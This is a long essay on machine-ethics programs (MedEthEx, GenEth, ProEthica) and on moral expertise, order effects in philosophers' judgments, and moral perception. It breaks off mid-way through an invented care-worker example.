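A simpler program might give each duty a fixed weight (*h* for harm, *g* for good and *a* for autonomy) and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express how the duties relate, and their own cases show why. The program gets the chemotherapy case right only if 2*h* + 2*g* − 2*a* is above zero, so *h* + *g* must be greater than *a*. It gets the religious patient's case right only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*h* + *g*). Since *h* + *g* is greater than *a*, 3*a* must also be greater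 than 4*a*. That requires *a* to be negative, which would make respect for autonomy count against an action. The problem is partly due to the scale, since suitable weights would exist if a fully autonomous refusal scored ten instead of two.

MedEthEx can explain its choices accurately because the four conditions determine them. A user who asked about the contaminated pills could learn which conditions applied and that one of them came from the chemotherapy patient's case. But Anderson and colleagues accept the religious patient's refusal because people should control what others do to their bodies, and the program doesn't contain that reason, only the requirement that autonomy be at least +3.

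The user must also make the hardest judgment before the program subtracts anything. Suppose the religious patient's family would disown him for taking the antibiotic. He might then be refusing because of his faith or because of pressure, and the recommendation depends on whether the user enters +2 or +1. Anderson and colleagues designed an interface that guides this choice with questions drawn from ethicists' knowledge, but the questions help only if one of them is about his family.

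### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), applies the method to other dilemmas and lets an ethicist add morally relevant features as the cases require them. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a difference between them. For example, an ethicist might tell GenEth that a car should take control from a speeding driver, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. If the two cases have the same scores for speed and the driver's autonomy, the ethicist can add the prevention of harm to people as a new feature to distinguish them. GenEth can therefore include a consideration that nobody had coded, once an ethicist has noticed it.

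Until then, the learned rule may go wrong. GenEth starts from a rule that any action is preferable to any other, and narrows it only as far as the training cases require. From six driving cases it learned five alternative conditions. An action can meet one just by being better at keeping the car in its lane, and another just by being better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer her back towards him. The lane condition makes taking control preferable, and the harm condition makes leaving her alone preferable, so the rule ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the rule. Adding this case would force a correction, but someone would have to think of the case before it could be added.

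The Andersons evaluated GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, a variant of Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. In their version, ethicists answer multiple-choice questions about what to do, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists answered 28 questions on four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's.

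One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the program was bound to give the answers it had been taught. Those questions help show whether other ethicists share the project's judgments, but only the remaining 11 or so test how well the rules apply to new cases.

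Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the ethicists sided with the program on every question, but on six questions that majority depended on the project's own ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, and no question had more than two dissenters, so six questions must have had exactly two. The four outside ethicists split evenly on those six.

The most disputed dilemmas were about reconsidering a refused treatment, the problem the team had built MedEthEx to handle. The team had chosen biomedical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would rise if the questions described the ethical features more pointedly. That may be true, but such wording would do part of the ethicists' analysis for them.

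The test also compares only verdicts, so an ethicist who thinks that no machine should ever overrule a person would count as agreeing with GenEth about the driver on his way to hospital. Testing reasons would have required asking the ethicists to judge the conditions that the program applied and to say whether anything was missing from them.

### ProEthica and automatic coding

SIROCCO and the Andersons' programs depend on people to turn stories into symbols or scores. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, which gives much of this work to a language model. Like SIROCCO, ProEthica uses NSPE's code and the board's past cases. It also has an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each kind of item the model should look for.

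Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, demonstrate the system on an NSPE case about an engineer who used AI to write a report and to help prepare design documents. The language model goes through the text in three passes. The first extracts the people's roles, the circumstances and the available resources, such as code provisions. The second extracts principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and the third extracts actions and events in order. The user reviews each pass's results and can correct them. In the demonstration, the model found more than 130 items, and the user edited five definitions and approved three classes of item that the ontology had lacked.

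ProEthica then looks for conflicts among these items. For this case, it reported two tensions between principles, such as efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time and checking the work. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. The user can view these results beside a timeline of the case and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

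This system could identify a consideration that no programmer had anticipated, because the model can propose items beyond a fixed list. The demonstration is weak evidence that it would, because the board had already decided the case and the published text includes its analysis. If the model read that analysis, it may have collected considerations that the board had found, whereas an engineer with a new problem has only the facts.

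Some of the extracted items also look inaccurate. One action is "Uses AI without verification", but according to the board's questions, as NSPE prints them, the engineer checked the report thoroughly and reviewed the design "at a high level". The ethics of the case depends largely on that difference in care, which the label omits. One event is "Client requests AI design", yet the board asks whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI at all, which would be an odd question if the client had requested it. These may only be loose labels for better descriptions stored elsewhere in the system. But they passed the user's review in the published demonstration, so human review may not catch this kind of mistake.

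The 2025 paper reported better alignment with professional standards than ordinary language models achieved, but gave no figures. The first published figures are for retrieval. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, used 119 NSPE cases to test whether the system could find the precedents that the board had cited. The system found them at three to eight times the rate expected by chance, and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. The share of cited precedents that a user would see depends on how many cases the system returns. If it returned ten of the other 118, it would find between 25% and 68% of the cited precedents, while a random selection would include about 8%. If it returned three, it would find only 8% to 20%.

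The system can show which extracted items made two cases similar, whereas comparing whole sections gives a score without an explanation. An engineer could see that the system retrieved a precedent because it involves the same principle, and dismiss it if the engineer in that case had a quite different role from hers.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) adds a study in which people with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting a case helpful for analysing it. That is encouraging for a tool meant to assist ethics committees. But a clear display of the conflict between efficiency and competence might seem helpful even if the analysis had missed a more serious problem. Researchers could check for missed problems by having ethicists analyse new cases without seeing ProEthica's output, then comparing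 the two analyses. In 2025 Rauch announced a comparison with expert-annotated cases, but the two studies in his dissertation measure retrieval and helpfulness instead.

### When the experts are wrong

All these programs treat what experts have decided as correct, so they will reproduce the experts' mistakes. For example, NSPE's code once forbade engineers to compete on price, on the ground that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the ban violated competition law. The court didn't decide whether the ban was good ethics, but few people today would think it unethical for an engineer to quote a price to a client who is still choosing whom to hire. A program that had learned from opinions applying the ban would have advised against this, and its advice would have counted as correct in a test against those opinions.

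Anderson and colleagues correct errors with a procedure taken from Rawls. They test the learned rule on further cases and revise it wherever it conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. This can repair a rule that sends a car towards a child, because any ethicist would object, but not a mistake that the ethicists share. Suppose they tend to see depression behind any choice they find hard to understand, and so score the man with the facial growth as less than fully autonomous, though he has thought carefully about surgery and doesn't want it. A rule learned from their scores would repeat the mistake, and testing it on further cases wouldn't reveal the problem because they would score those cases the same way.

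*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* raises a different objection to the Andersons' method. It defends a single duty for machines, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means bringing about a good enough expected outcome for people's well-being. The Andersons prefer Ross's theory because it allows for exceptions they consider necessary, but the paper argues that this begs the question. Someone who accepts the single duty may think some of those exceptions are mistakes, and a program trained on cases that assume the exceptions are correct cannot settle the dispute.

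The Andersons avoid part of this problem by limiting what their programs should decide. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, but that GenEth can help show whether a disagreement is about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much weight they deserve. Rick's aunts know the same facts but differ over a son's place between his parents, so they would find that they disagree about weight. Knowing this might help them talk to each other, but the program would not give Rick a recommendation.

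A user can more easily find an expert's mistake if she can read the expert's argument. SIROCCO and ProEthica direct an engineer to past cases in which the board gave its reasons, and she may find that the reasoning is poor or that her own situation is different. A nurse using MedEthEx could trace a recommendation to the case of the man with the facial growth and learn that the ethicists had favoured trying again. To judge whether they were right, she would need to know why they thought his refusal was less than fully autonomous, but the program stores that judgment as +1, without their reasons.

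## Who counts as an expert in ethical reasoning, and what does an expert's approval show?

Truth-Teller's graders were ethicists, and MedEthEx learned from cases on which ethicists agreed. Both teams assumed that ethicists' judgments about ethics are worth more than other people's, which many philosophers have doubted. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, observe that a doctor seems prudent when she consults a kidney specialist, but many people find it scandalous when she consults a moral expert. They cite Gilbert Ryle, who thought there was nothing in morality to be an expert about, and Bernard Williams, who called it a notorious fact that ethics has no experts.

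Part of the disagreement comes from the word "expert". Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a 45-year-old man with a gangrenous leg who has refused an amputation that would probably extend his life. The infection now threatens to kill him soon, and it has become unclear whether he can still decide for himself. His wife says he wants to live and begs the surgeon to operate. His son says he would rather die than be disabled. Imagine that three people offer to help:

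- A retired nurse usually knows what ought to be done in such cases, but can't explain how she knows. She has moral knowledge.
- A philosopher can find the considerations on each side, show how they bear on the decision and spot a bad argument. He has analytical skill, though he may be no better than the surgeon at choosing.
- A senior doctor from another hospital knows how staff assess a patient's ability to decide, who may speak for him if he can't, and how people cope after an amputation. She has professional knowledge.

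Some philosophers count only people like the nurse as moral experts. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, for instance, defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to get moral matters right. Others recognize several kinds of expert. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, takes up Julia Driver's distinction between people who judge well, people who act well and people who understand the nature of morality. He compares them to a fluent speaker, a poet and a grammarian, who are all experts in the same language. Rasmussen (2016), in *Clinical Ethics Consultants are not "Ethics" Experts*, argues that decisions in hospital cases almost never rest on moral judgments alone, which makes the doctor's contribution hard to replace.

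Approval from different experts is therefore evidence of different things. If the nurse approves of an analysis, its verdict is probably right. If the philosopher approves, its reasons are probably coherent and leave out nothing obvious. The doctor's approval suggests that the analysis describes the hospital's duties and options correctly.

### Singer's case for moral experts

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have advantages over other people. As Watson and Guidry-Grimes summarise him, philosophers are unusually good at detecting invalid inferences, understand moral concepts, and can think about moral questions full time. It is therefore reasonable to expect them to reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone with little training and little time. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports that Singer also thought a moral expert gathers information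 and eliminates bias.

Singer infers moral knowledge from analytical skill. R. G. Frey objected in 1978 that what matters is whether the resulting judgments are right, not how skillfully they are argued. Watson and Guidry-Grimes illustrate the worry with creation science. Someone could study its concepts for years and argue carefully within it, and still be no help with a scientific decision. Similarly, if a philosopher starts from a bad moral premise, skill in argument may only help them reach a bad verdict faster than other people.

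Many ethicists claim less for themselves than Singer did. The philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not consider themselves ethics experts, apparently because they took an expert to be someone who knows better than others what is right. But they broadly agreed that their background gave them something to contribute. *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die* recommends that philosophers tell decision-makers which features of a situation matter ethically and admit when the conclusion remains contested.

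This modest claim is nearly enough for judging reasons. A philosopher can notice that an analysis of the amputation treats the wife's wishes as if they were her husband's, without knowing whether the surgeon should operate. But he also has to notice when an analysis leaves out something important, which requires knowing what is important. A grader who cared only about survival would not notice if an analysis left out the son's testimony. David Archard, another critic of moral expertise, argues that philosophers build their theories on a common-sense morality that everyone already knows. If he is right, graders already have most of the moral knowledge they need as ordinary people, and their training makes them better at applying it.

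### The credentials problem

Suppose Rick wants a moral expert's advice on whether to tell his mother about his father's affair. He would hardly need an expert if he could already tell good advice from bad, but if he can't, he doesn't know which adviser is an expert. Cholbi named this the credentials problem in 2007. It is less serious in other fields, because people can check whether it rains when a forecaster says it will, or whether a dentist's treatment stops a toothache. If Rick follows advice to tell his mother and she is heartbroken, that doesn't show that the advice was bad.

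In his later work, Cholbi separates two conditions for moral expertise. The expert must know considerably more about right and wrong than the common knowledge that people should not normally lie or cause harm, and other people must have good grounds for trusting her advice. The retired nurse might be right about every patient she has met, but a family meeting her for the first time would have no grounds for believing that she is.

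In most fields, non-experts judge expertise by credentials, experience and track record. A doctorate in philosophy is good evidence of analytical skill, and twenty years on a ward are good evidence of professional knowledge, but neither is good evidence of moral knowledge. Nobody can compile a track record of correct moral verdicts without first deciding which verdicts were correct. Rick might also look at how an adviser lives. Watson and Guidry-Grimes, citing Cholbi, think it would be difficult to trust people who do not act in the spirit of their own advice. But an adulterer could still give Rick excellent reasons to be honest.

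The problem is easier to manage when an expert gives reasons. If one of Rick's aunts points out that his mother is about to put her savings into his father's business, he can check the fact and see why it matters, though he hadn't thought of it himself. But he can't easily see what his aunt has overlooked. Researchers who recruit ethicists as graders are in a similar position. They can follow a grader's criticism of an argument but may not realise that the grader has missed a better one.

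### Expertise without the correct theory

Many sceptics reject moral expertise because, they argue, knowing which verdicts are correct would require the correct moral theory, and philosophers can't agree on one. Ho (2016) replies in *Keeping it Ethically Real* that ethics expertise, in one sense, is the ability to use two methods that don't depend on any such theory.

In *Making Ethical Progress without Ethical Theories*, Ho (2015) argues that people who agree to settle a dispute by giving reasons commit themselves to a "default principle" that a person may do what she wants unless someone who wants to stop her has a good reason. He reasons that either she must justify acting or the other person must justify stopping her. If she had to justify acting, a woman alone on a desert island would need a justification before she did anything, which is absurd. So the other person must justify stopping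 her.

The island example proves less than Ho needs. A man alone on an island can burn rubbish wherever he likes, but it is no longer absurd to ask him for a reason if he wants to do it under a neighbour's window. The default principle also leaves many questions open. If Rick's father asks him to keep quiet and can't say why he should, Rick may tell his mother, but he still doesn't know whether he ought to. Ho accepts that the principle cannot settle a dispute between two patients who need the same liver, because neither is restricting the other.

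His other method is the argument by parity, in which someone points to a similar case that both sides agree on and asks how the disputed case differs. Opponents of same-sex marriage often said that marriage was for procreation, but they accepted marriages between infertile couples, so they had to find another difference or give up the objection.

Arguments by parity can also lead people to the opposite of the intended conclusion. In one of Ho's examples, a vegetarian asks people who would never eat a dog why they eat cows and pigs. *Is Moral Expertise Possible* (2016) responds with a memory of two years in the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, on the Micronesian island of Kosrae. People there ate dogs, and they saw the likeness between dogs and pigs as a reason to keep doing so. Ho concedes that the method needs some shared beliefs and that people can restore consistency by changing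 how they treat either case. He notes that some American counties stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone to avoid issuing them to gay couples.

Cholbi thinks Ho overlooks why people consult moral experts. They do so when their shared assumptions no longer settle a question and their intuitions conflict, and they need to know why one answer is better. According to Cholbi, only a moral theory can explain this, so an expert must know the correct one. If utilitarianism is correct, every moral expert must be a utilitarian. He also rejects Ho's comparison with physicists, who remain experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible. Physicists can agree on what they observe, whereas people usually consult a moral expert because they disagree about the particular judgments that a theory would have to explain.

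This objection is stronger against experts' verdicts than against their analyses. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could both tell the surgeon to find out whether the man understands that he will die without the operation, and to treat his wife and son as witnesses to his wishes. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* lists several points on which hospital ethicists agree, including that a patient who is able to decide may refuse all treatment. It also notes that many hard cases depend on uncertain facts. If graders had to meet Cholbi's requirement, researchers would have to settle which moral theory is correct before recruiting any.

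Ho's reply therefore answers part of the sceptics' objection. People can become skilled at exchanging reasons without knowing the correct theory, and a non-expert can often follow the exchange well enough to see who is good at it. But skilled people may not reach the correct verdict. A vegetarian and a dog-eater could both reason without error about dogs and pigs and end up disagreeing more than they did before.

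### How experienced reasoners differ from novices

Ashley and Keefer compared 14 students from a leading suburban high school near Pittsburgh with six graduate students of medical ethics. Both groups read the same 12 dilemmas about disclosing information. Nine involved health workers and their clients, and three were set in young people's workplaces. The students wrote down what the person in each dilemma should do and why.

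In one dilemma, Dr Lewis believes that an elderly patient needs more than three days in hospital to rest from her demanding family. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, will pay for only three. He must decide whether to report that she has a more serious condition so that it will cover a longer stay. One graduate student said no, because this would cheat everyone who pays for the system, and thought social services should deal with the family. Another said Dr Lewis should look for a free-care fund, a nursing home or a different but accurate diagnosis that would cover a longer stay. If all of these failed and he thought she medically needed to stay, this student said, he should report the more serious condition and explain to the patient why he was doing so.

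Ashley and Keefer classed the answer about cheating as an appeal to a decisive principle. They classed the answer about the free-care fund as reasoning from a role obligation, here a doctor's obligation to provide adequate care. A third group of answers was based mainly on consequences. Of the graduate students' 63 answers, 68% were based on role obligations, compared with 28% of the high school students' 149. Ashley and Keefer also sorted the answers into three levels of complexity. At the highest level, a student might describe circumstances in which a different obligation would apply, or explain why an alternative action would be wrong. Nearly 40% of the graduate students' answers were based on role obligations and reached this level, compared with about 3% of the high school students'.

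A more complex answer is not always better. The student who thought of the free-care fund found options that the other missed, but never mentioned the people who would pay for the false report. The other student's argument was entirely about those people. An ethicist could reasonably fault both answers.

The results also don't show that studying ethics caused the difference. The graduate students were older and probably knew more about medicine. Ashley and Keefer suspect that medical knowledge is not the whole explanation, and that working through selected cases teaches people to ask which facts would change the answer. They did not test this by comparing students before and after such teaching. They also had not yet checked whether different people would classify the answers the same way.

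They had chosen dilemmas that invited comparison and expected the graduate students to reason like casuists, but even these students made few explicit comparisons between cases. A grader who regarded casuistry as the mark of expertise would have underrated most of these students.

### Do philosophers resist order and wording?

Singer expected moral experts to eliminate bias. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of two cases affects philosophers' judgments of them, and found that it does, about as much as it affects other people's. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the bias. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group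 were told to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question.

The participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

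People who read Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just read Push or Drop gave it 4.2. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable sign that philosophers were less affected by order than others, or that reflection reduced the effect. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% when Push or Drop came first. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that specialists are more affected by order.

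The experiment on wording used two cases, a disease expected to kill 800 people and a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In whichever case they read first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by deaths, and 32% when they were described by people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

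Some of these responses may be rational. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the wording had less effect in the next case, where the same phrases should have had the same meaning. Participants might also learn something about Switch by thinking about Push first. But 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the related principle about harming people as a means, so Push should not have taught them much.

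Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings on order effects in philosophers' judgments. These findings count against relying on a philosopher's quick verdict, but the participants only rated actions or chose between programmes, and never had to assess anyone's reasons. The evidence on philosophers' ability to assess reasons is more favourable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn, in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. A philosopher may well be good at finding the flaw in an argument about Push and still rate Switch differently on another day.

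### Using experts as a standard

Researchers who ask experts for the right verdict on a hard case are relying on the experts' moral knowledge, which is the hardest kind of expertise to establish. They have better grounds for asking experts whether the reasons are good. Two ethicists could disagree about whether Dr Lewis may ever file a false report, yet agree that he should look for a free-care fund first. Researchers can check whether graders separate these questions by recording each grader's own verdict alongside the marks. If graders who reject an answer's verdict give its reasons much lower marks than graders who accept it, the marks partly measure agreement with the verdict. Some of that difference would be legitimate, since a grader who thinks nothing could justify the false report will find the reasons for it weak.

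Ethicists' disagreement about verdicts would be more worrying if they also disagreed about reasons. McClimans and Slowther (2016), in *Moral Expertise in the Clinic*, defend ethicists by noting that doctors and scientists disagree too. *Is Moral Expertise Possible* responds that palm readers also disagree, and that scientists argue against a background of shared evidence that ethics largely lacks. Ethicists have a better answer if they agree on which analyses are good or bad. To test this, researchers need several graders to mark the same texts independently.

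A larger group is also more likely to notice an omission, especially if its members have different training. A philosopher might see that an answer about Dr Lewis ignores the people who pay for Medicare, and a nurse might know that no nursing home would take the patient at such short notice. But averaging the marks will not remove a bias that all the graders share. If a thousand philosophers all read Push before Switch, their average rating of Switch would be very precise but would still depend on the order. Researchers should therefore give different graders the texts in different orders.

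The graders should not know who wrote each text. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that replacing "saved" with "die" could change the share of philosophers choosing a gamble by 47 percentage points. The words "written by a computer" might affect philosophers' marks too, although the study did not test this. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, since the ethicists who graded Truth-Teller could probably recognise its repetitive sentences. Researchers can edit all the texts into a similar style, without adding or removing reasons, and ask the graders afterwards to guess who wrote each one.

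Even when experts' marks are collected well, it is unclear how far other people should defer to them. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe two philosophers' opposing views. Linda Zagzebski argues that an expert's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, because people who defer to experts end up with more true beliefs. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who defers so completely could not reject even an outrageous claim. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial, whose testimony the jury weighs with the other evidence. Lackey's view suits ethics better, because it is hard to show that an expert's ethical verdicts are usually right. It also gives graders a reason to explain their marks. Readers can check the texts for the "what if" questions that Truth-Teller's graders found missing, but they can do little with a 6 for completeness.

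Experts should also write analyses of the same cases from the same information, and other experts should grade these together with the machine's. Otherwise, nobody knows what mark a good human analysis would receive. One expert's analysis would make a poor answer key because, like the board's citations in SIROCCO's test, it may leave out good points. For example, if the key were the graduate student's answer about cheating, a program that suggested the free-care fund would get no credit for it.

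## What makes an ethical analysis perceptive rather than merely plausible?

Graders need some idea of what separates a good ethical analysis from a passable one. Truth-Teller's graders could give their top mark for context sensitivity to a "perceptive" text, but it is not obvious what makes a text perceptive rather than merely plausible.

A plausible analysis sounds sensible and has no obvious errors, but it might fit many other cases equally well. The advice to "balance honesty against kindness" could apply to Rick, to a doctor with bad news, or to a woman whose friend has a bad haircut. A perceptive analysis picks out what matters in this case, including what people easily miss, and shows how it bears on the decision. Several philosophers have tried to explain how people do this.

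### Seeing which facts matter

Iris Murdoch, the British novelist and philosopher, described a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife silly and vulgar but always behaves beautifully towards her. Then she begins to suspect that she herself has been snobbish, so she makes an effort to look at the young woman fairly. Gradually she comes to see her as spontaneous rather than vulgar. Her behaviour hasn't changed, so an observer would notice no difference, but Murdoch thought she had made moral progress because she now sees her daughter-in-law more justly.

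Lawrence Blum, an American philosopher influenced by Murdoch, argues in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that good principles and skill at deliberation may be useless to someone who doesn't see the moral features of a situation. Suppose Rick firmly believes that nobody should be cheated out of their savings. This belief won't help his mother if he walks past the investment papers on her kitchen table without wondering what they are.

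In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. He imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She knows that the party would be fun and that her friend is open to being comforted, and she could act on either fact. She stays with her friend because she sees the trouble as the salient fact. McDowell doubts that she could work this out in every situation from a ranking of concerns fixed in advance. Sometimes a person's feelings are not the most important thing because sparing them would violate someone else's right, and a kind person has to be able to recognize when this is the case.

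McDowell also thinks that the salient reason can "silence" others instead of outweighing them. On this view, the fun of the party is no reason at all to leave the friend, at least for now. This could affect how a grader marks an analysis of Josh's case, in which a murderer asks for his ex-wife's address. An adviser who balanced the murderer's wish to know against the woman's life would reach the right verdict, but would have treated the wish as a reason when it had no weight.

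Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, defines perception as the "ability to discern, acutely and responsively, the salient features of one's particular situation". Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, explains that these include features nobody anticipated, those that matter only in a certain context, and the value of particular people and relationships. Nussbaum compares the skill to that of a doctor whose patient has unexpected symptoms. The doctor needs her textbooks, but they don't fully cover how to respond to this patient.

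Perception can reveal new options as well as new reasons. In Hole's example, a cook asks her spouse whether a disgusting dinner was good, and he doesn't want to lie or to hurt her. A perceptive spouse might notice that she is particularly proud of a side dish, which he can honestly praise. He might also realise that she would be better off in the long run if he told her the truth about the whole meal.

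Philosophers disagree about whether this skill depends on principles. Hole argues that people need principles to know where to look, as a wrestler choosing his lunch needs some idea of which foods are good for him. Tsu denies that rules play any essential role in moral perception. A grader doesn't have to settle this, because an adviser who noticed the papers on the kitchen table was perceptive whether a rule or long experience made her look.

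A perceptive analysis must also recognise why the facts it notices matter. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner argue that human attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant features. Hutton, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, replies that this sensitivity cannot give people moral knowledge unless they also have a capacity to become aware of moral properties. A man on a bus might keep glancing at a lost child without realising that he ought to help. Similarly, an analysis can list the investment papers among the facts about Rick's family without connecting them to his decision.

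### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher best known for doubting that morality depends on principles, argues that people need to look closely at each case because a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or make no difference. He calls this the holism of reasons. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is wiping someone's brow. This is considerate, which is usually a reason to do it, but it is no reason if the person is a torturer sweating over his work.

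A fact can also change the force of a reason without being a reason itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a joke. The joke's humour counts in favour of telling it only if the audience will appreciate it. If the joke is offensive, its humour may not count at all. If the mood is too sombre and a laugh would help, the humour counts for more than usual. An adviser who listed only the reasons for and against telling the joke might therefore leave out the fact that decides the matter.

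Dancy's opponents, generalists, hold that moral thought depends on principles. Some accept his examples but reply that a principle can determine when a feature counts. On one reading of Kant, for instance, someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only if the action is consistent with the moral law. That general principle might explain why the torturer's comfort doesn't count.

Generalists can also build the exceptions into the reason. A person's reason to keep a promise would then be that she made it, that nobody forced her to, and that the promised act is not immoral. Dancy objects that only the promise counts in favour of keeping it. The absence of force allows the promise to count, but it isn't why people keep their promises.

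Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, makes a different objection, that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. The humour of a remark might matter only because of the pleasure it gives, and pleasure might count in the same way everywhere. Crisp also finds it hard to believe that causing suffering to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an action. When a vet hurts a dog by setting its leg, the pain still seems to count against the treatment, even though the treatment is justified, and she should avoid causing it if she can.

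Crisp's example suggests that some reasons are more stable than Dancy's examples imply. But generalists can value close attention to cases too. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) complains that many writers treat such attention as if it belonged to Dancy's side. Both sides can agree that an adviser should check whether a feature has its usual force before relying on it. MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for cases in which patients refuse treatment, could not check this, because under its learned rule a higher score for autonomy could only help an option.

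### Understanding why

An adviser might give a perceptive reason only because someone else told him what to write. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes knowing why something is right or wrong from understanding why. Suppose Rick should tell his mother about the affair because she is about to put her savings into his father's business. According to Hills, someone who understands this can, in suitable circumstances, do six things:

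- follow another person's explanation of why Rick should tell her;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the fact about the savings that he should, or probably should, tell her;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from similar facts, such as a mother who is about to guarantee her husband's loan;
- give the correct reason when told only that Rick should tell her;
- give the correct reason when told the right answer to the similar case.

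A friend who hears the reason from Rick's aunt may know why Rick should speak and be able to repeat her explanation word for word. But if he can't see the connection to the mother who is guaranteeing a loan, he hasn't understood it. This kind of understanding could also explain why it seems odd to take moral conclusions on trust. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses the idea that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments.

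A single written analysis mainly shows whether the writer can explain something. GPT-3 could write a justification for almost any verdict, so a good explanation is weak evidence of the other abilities. A grader has to change the case or supply a new one to test them.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's account is too narrow. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters in acquiring it. A woman who lost her savings to a dishonest husband might see at once what is wrong in Rick's family but be unable to say much about it. McDowell similarly allows that a kind person may think of what she does only as "the thing to do". Graders who read written analyses will therefore underrate perceptive people who explain themselves badly. But someone who wants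 advice from a stranger or a machine also needs the explanation, because she usually has no other way to judge whether the adviser has understood the situation.

### Five tests

A grader can draw five questions from these accounts:

- Does the analysis use a relevant fact that the description doesn't emphasise? The fact must be in the case or be a reasonable inference from it.
- Would the analysis have to change if one relevant fact changed? If every sentence could stay the same, the analysis didn't depend on that fact.
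- Does it explain why one reason outweighs another here, or why a reason that usually matters has no force? "Safety is more important" only states a conclusion.
- Does it include a good option that the question leaves out?
- Does it identify a missing fact that would affect the advice? "More information is needed" is true of nearly every case, so the analysis should specify the fact and what would follow from it.

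A test of perceptiveness should use cases that contain something a sensible reader could miss. Some cases are too obvious for this. For example, nobody needs a subtle analysis of whether to give a baby a rattlesnake, and searching for a hidden consideration would waste time.

### An illustration: Mr Osei's £20

In an invented case, a care worker named Grace visits Mr Osei, aged 84, every weekday to help him wash and dress. On Fridays he gives her £20 to thank her, and he is hurt when she tries to refuse. Her agency forbids staff to accept money from clients. Last Friday he gave her £20 when she arrived and another £20 when she left. She asks whether she should keep accepting the money.

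A generic analysis might read as follows:

> Grace faces a conflict between respecting Mr Osei's wishes and following her employer's rules. Accepting the money respects his autonomy and spares his feelings, but it could blur professional boundaries and put her job at risk. She should thank him, explain the policy kindly and speak to her manager if he insists.

A more perceptive one might be:

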